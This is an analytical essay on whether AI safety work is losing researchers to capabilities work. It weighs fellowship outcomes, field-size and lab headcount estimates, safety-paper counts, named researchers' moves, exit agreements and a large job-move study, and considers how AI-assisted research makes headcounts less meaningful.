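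Defenders of these programmes argue that they can help even if many of their graduates go into capabilities work. Suppose a programme sends 500 people into safety and 500 into capabilities, in a world with 1,000 safety researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers. The number of capabilities researchers per safety researcher falls from ten to seven. This is a good argument if the balance between the two fields is what matters, but a much weaker one if the danger depends on how quickly models become more powerful, since the programme has also added 500 people to that work. A single graduate who founds a successful lab could also have more effect than hundreds of others.

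Even accurate figures on alumni would be weak evidence about the shortfall claim, because people who apply for a safety fellowship are already interested in safety. The claim is largely about graduates who might have applied but took a pretraining job instead, and they don't appear in any programme's records. Researchers could ask new pretraining staff whether they had considered safety work, and what it would have taken for them to choose it. Jacob Coxon's account of his career is the sort of answer they might get, but he is only one person.

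### The size of the safety field

The number of people who work on safety is also uncertain. One estimate from September 2025 put it at about 1,100 full-time staff, with 600 in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy, governance and advocacy. The same author's estimate for 2022 was about 400. According to a curve fitted to the data since 2010, technical staff increased by 21% a year.

Both estimates came from listing organisations and judging how many people at each worked on safety, partly from their websites. The later list was more complete, so some of the increase since 2022 may be due to better counting. Readers pointed out that the author had missed many academics and Chinese groups. A member of one university centre said it had about 18 technical staff, while the list had ten.

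The figures for the labs look especially low. The list gives Anthropic 40 technical safety staff, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. Six months later, Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, argued that safety roles were a tiny part of the leading companies' spending. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, which summarises her column, she counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 staff.

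About 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI, and xAI had only two or three. OpenAI can hardly have gone from 15 to 200 safety researchers in six months, so most of the difference must come from what each count includes. Mentat complains that Olson's figure has no clear definition of safety work. The 3.4% is also a share of all company employees, including sales and legal staff, so it doesn't show the ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers.

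Using Olson's figures for the labs would raise the estimate for the whole field from about 1,100 to nearly 1,400. The field is small enough on either estimate that 50 extra departures a year would matter. But the two counts of OpenAI's safety staff differ by about 185 people, far more than the number of publicly known moves in both directions. Comparing one author's count for 2025 with another's for 2026 could easily give a false impression of a drain or a boom.

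The number of newcomers is large compared with either total. By one estimate from spring 2026, 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete research fellowships that year. Some will do two fellowships and others will return to university, but there can't be enough established safety jobs for all of them unless the field grows extremely quickly. At the junior level, a shortage of jobs and supervisors may currently limit safety work more than a shortage of willing people.

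Published research is another measure of growth. A separate analysis used a language model to identify which of 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences were about AI safety, based on their titles and abstracts.

| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026, two conferences | 999 | 8.3% |

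Safety papers increased about tenfold between 2023 and 2026, while labs were competing fiercely for researchers. This growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition has shrunk safety research, though it doesn't rule out a shortfall.

The share may also exaggerate the growth. If labs keep more of their capabilities results secret, safety papers become a larger share of what they publish, even if nobody changes roles. About a fifth of the safety papers were on alignment training, which can be hard to tell apart from ordinary post-training.

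Most of the recent safety papers came from people whom a list of safety organisations would miss. Of 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text the analysts could check, only 150 had a clear link to a known safety organisation or funder. A professor who starts working on interpretability adds to safety research without changing employers. If many professors have done that, the field has gained far more people than staff counts suggest.

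### Moves out of safety work since 2024

Anyone who counts arrivals in safety work since 2024 should also count departures over the same period. Weng's departure is one of the clearest. Her reported return to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement would put her in capabilities work, unless her job is mainly to make the process safe.

It is less clear when she changed role. She left safety work in 2024 if her work at Thinking Machines Lab was mainly on capabilities, or in 2026 if she worked on safety there too.

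The table below lists the possible role changes described above, from January 2024 to September 2026. It leaves out people who clearly stayed in safety work, such as Leike, and people whose job before or after the move is unknown.

| Person | Date | Possible change of role | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Schulman | August 2024 | Into safety, at Anthropic | Whether post-training is capabilities work |
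| Jacob Coxon | September 2026 | Into safety, at Anthropic | Rests on one newspaper's account, and lasted about a week |
| Aleksander Mądry | July 2024 | Out of safety, within OpenAI | He kept some safety work |
| Lilian Weng | 2024 or later | Out of safety, to a start-up and then reportedly OpenAI | When she changed role |
| Ilya Sutskever | June 2024 | Out of safety, to Safe Superintelligence | How he divides his time |
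| John Schulman | February 2025 | Out of safety, to a start-up | His job there |
| Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett | April 2025 | Out of safety, to Mechanize | Whether their work at Epoch AI was safety work |

Counting both arrivals but only Mądry and Weng as departures gives a net flow of zero. Counting everyone in the table gives two arrivals and seven departures, a net loss of five. Starting the table a year earlier would add Sutskever's 2023 move to superalignment and reduce that loss to four.

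These totals are too small, in a field of more than 1,000 people, to show whether the moves offset a drain. One unreported transfer of ten engineers would outweigh all of them. But the known departures are at least as numerous as the known arrivals, so it is hard to use the well-known moves as evidence that safety work is gaining people from capabilities.

### Who gets counted

Reporters write about well-known people, so any list based on the news over-represents them. In a hypothetical year, six famous researchers move into safety and two move out, while 40 unknown researchers move in and 90 move out. A count based on the news would show a gain of four people, when safety work had lost 46. The error could just as easily go the other way, if famous people left safety while ordinary engineers joined it.

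Lists based on news reports also miss people whose work changes gradually, such as Jeffrey Wu at OpenAI, or a safety researcher who spends a little more time on product work each month.

For years, OpenAI's exit agreements also affected what former employees said. The company asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing their vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left in April 2024, although he expected to lose his shares. After Vox reported on the agreements that May, OpenAI said it would not take away anyone's vested shares and released most former employees from the promise.

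The agreements didn't stop anyone from changing jobs, so they shouldn't have much effect on a count of moves. They matter more for explanations of why people moved, because some who left over safety before May 2024 may have kept quiet or given a vaguer reason. More people complained publicly afterwards, but that could be partly because they were freer to speak, not only because they were more worried. Comparing public resignations before and after that month is therefore a poor way to tell whether safety staff have become more likely to leave.

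Job titles can also make moves hard to classify. Before OpenAI's reorganisation in July 2026, Mia Glaese was both vice president of research and head of alignment, according to PYMNTS. She then became vice president of research and safety. A database that recorded her first title as "research" and her second as "safety" would show a move into safety, while one that treated her as a safety leader throughout would show no change. Someone who thought her new duties mostly involved building models might count her as a loss to safety work. Her titles alone aren't enough to tell which is most accurate.

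### What a large study of job moves can measure

Large sets of career records can let researchers study job moves without relying on examples of famous people. In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used about 535 million employment records from Revelio Labs to track AI workers' moves between companies in the United States, Europe and South-East Asia from 2010 to 2022.

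They first searched job titles and descriptions for 213 AI-related terms and classified a job as an AI job if it matched at least one. When a person's next job was at a different company, they recorded a move between the two companies, and they counted it as a move of AI talent if the job the person left was an AI job. They then added up the moves between each pair of companies for each year.

The study found that AI hiring became more concentrated. The top tenth of companies received 73.0% of the AI workers who moved in 2022, up from 55.8% in 2010. Companies that had hired more in the past also attracted more than their share of new recruits. In the United States, a company with ten times as many past AI hires would be expected to get about 11 times as many new ones. But the leading companies changed fairly often. About 73% of the most central American companies in the AI hiring network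 kept that position from one year to the next, compared with about 91% in the network of other workers.

These findings fit the part of the drain account in which a few large companies compete for the same people. But the study can't show whether those people left safety work. Its 213 terms belong to six categories (general technology, predictive AI, generative AI, robotics, automation products and hardware), none of which is for safety. The study puts an alignment researcher whose job description mentions a matching term in the same group as a pretraining engineer. It doesn't count a safety researcher with no usable title or description as an AI worker.

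Even if safety had its own category, the method would have trouble with role changes because it classifies each move only by the job the person leaves. It would record a safety researcher who joins another company's alignment team the same way as one who joins its pretraining team. Distinguishing the two would require classifying the new job as well.

The study also leaves out most of the employers in this debate because it covers only companies listed on a stock market. That excludes nonprofits, government institutes, and both OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which was listed in those years. Li and colleagues treat all the subsidiaries of a parent company as one employer, so going from Google Brain to DeepMind, both owned by Alphabet, would not count as a move. They stopped at 2022 because the records of job changes get worse after that, so the study ends before the superalignment team was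 founded and before any of the moves in the table above.

To test the drain claim, a similar study would need to include private labs and independent organisations, and classify each person's old and new jobs as safety, capabilities or unclear. The "unclear" group would probably be large, because many people at the labs have the title "member of technical staff". Researchers could reduce it by checking publications or asking a sample of people what they work on. SignalFire's figures on moves between labs would need the same additions.

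### When AI systems do some of the research

Counts of people will become less useful as AI systems do more of the research. Suppose a safety team has 20 researchers, and each directs AI systems that do the work of four more, so the team does the work of 100. If two people leave and nobody else can direct their systems, the team loses ten researchers' worth of work. If the remaining 18 can take over the systems, it loses only two researchers' worth.

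Suppose that nobody leaves, but the lab gives half of the team's computing power to a capabilities project. If the work of the AI systems falls by half, the team does the work of 60 researchers instead of 100. Safety work loses far more than it did when two people resigned, but a count of staff would show no change.

The same applies to capabilities work, so counting a move like Weng's as one person might understate its effect. A capabilities researcher who learns to automate alignment research could make a similar difference in the other direction. Comparing the two kinds of work would require labs to report how much computing power each receives, as well as how many people work on it.
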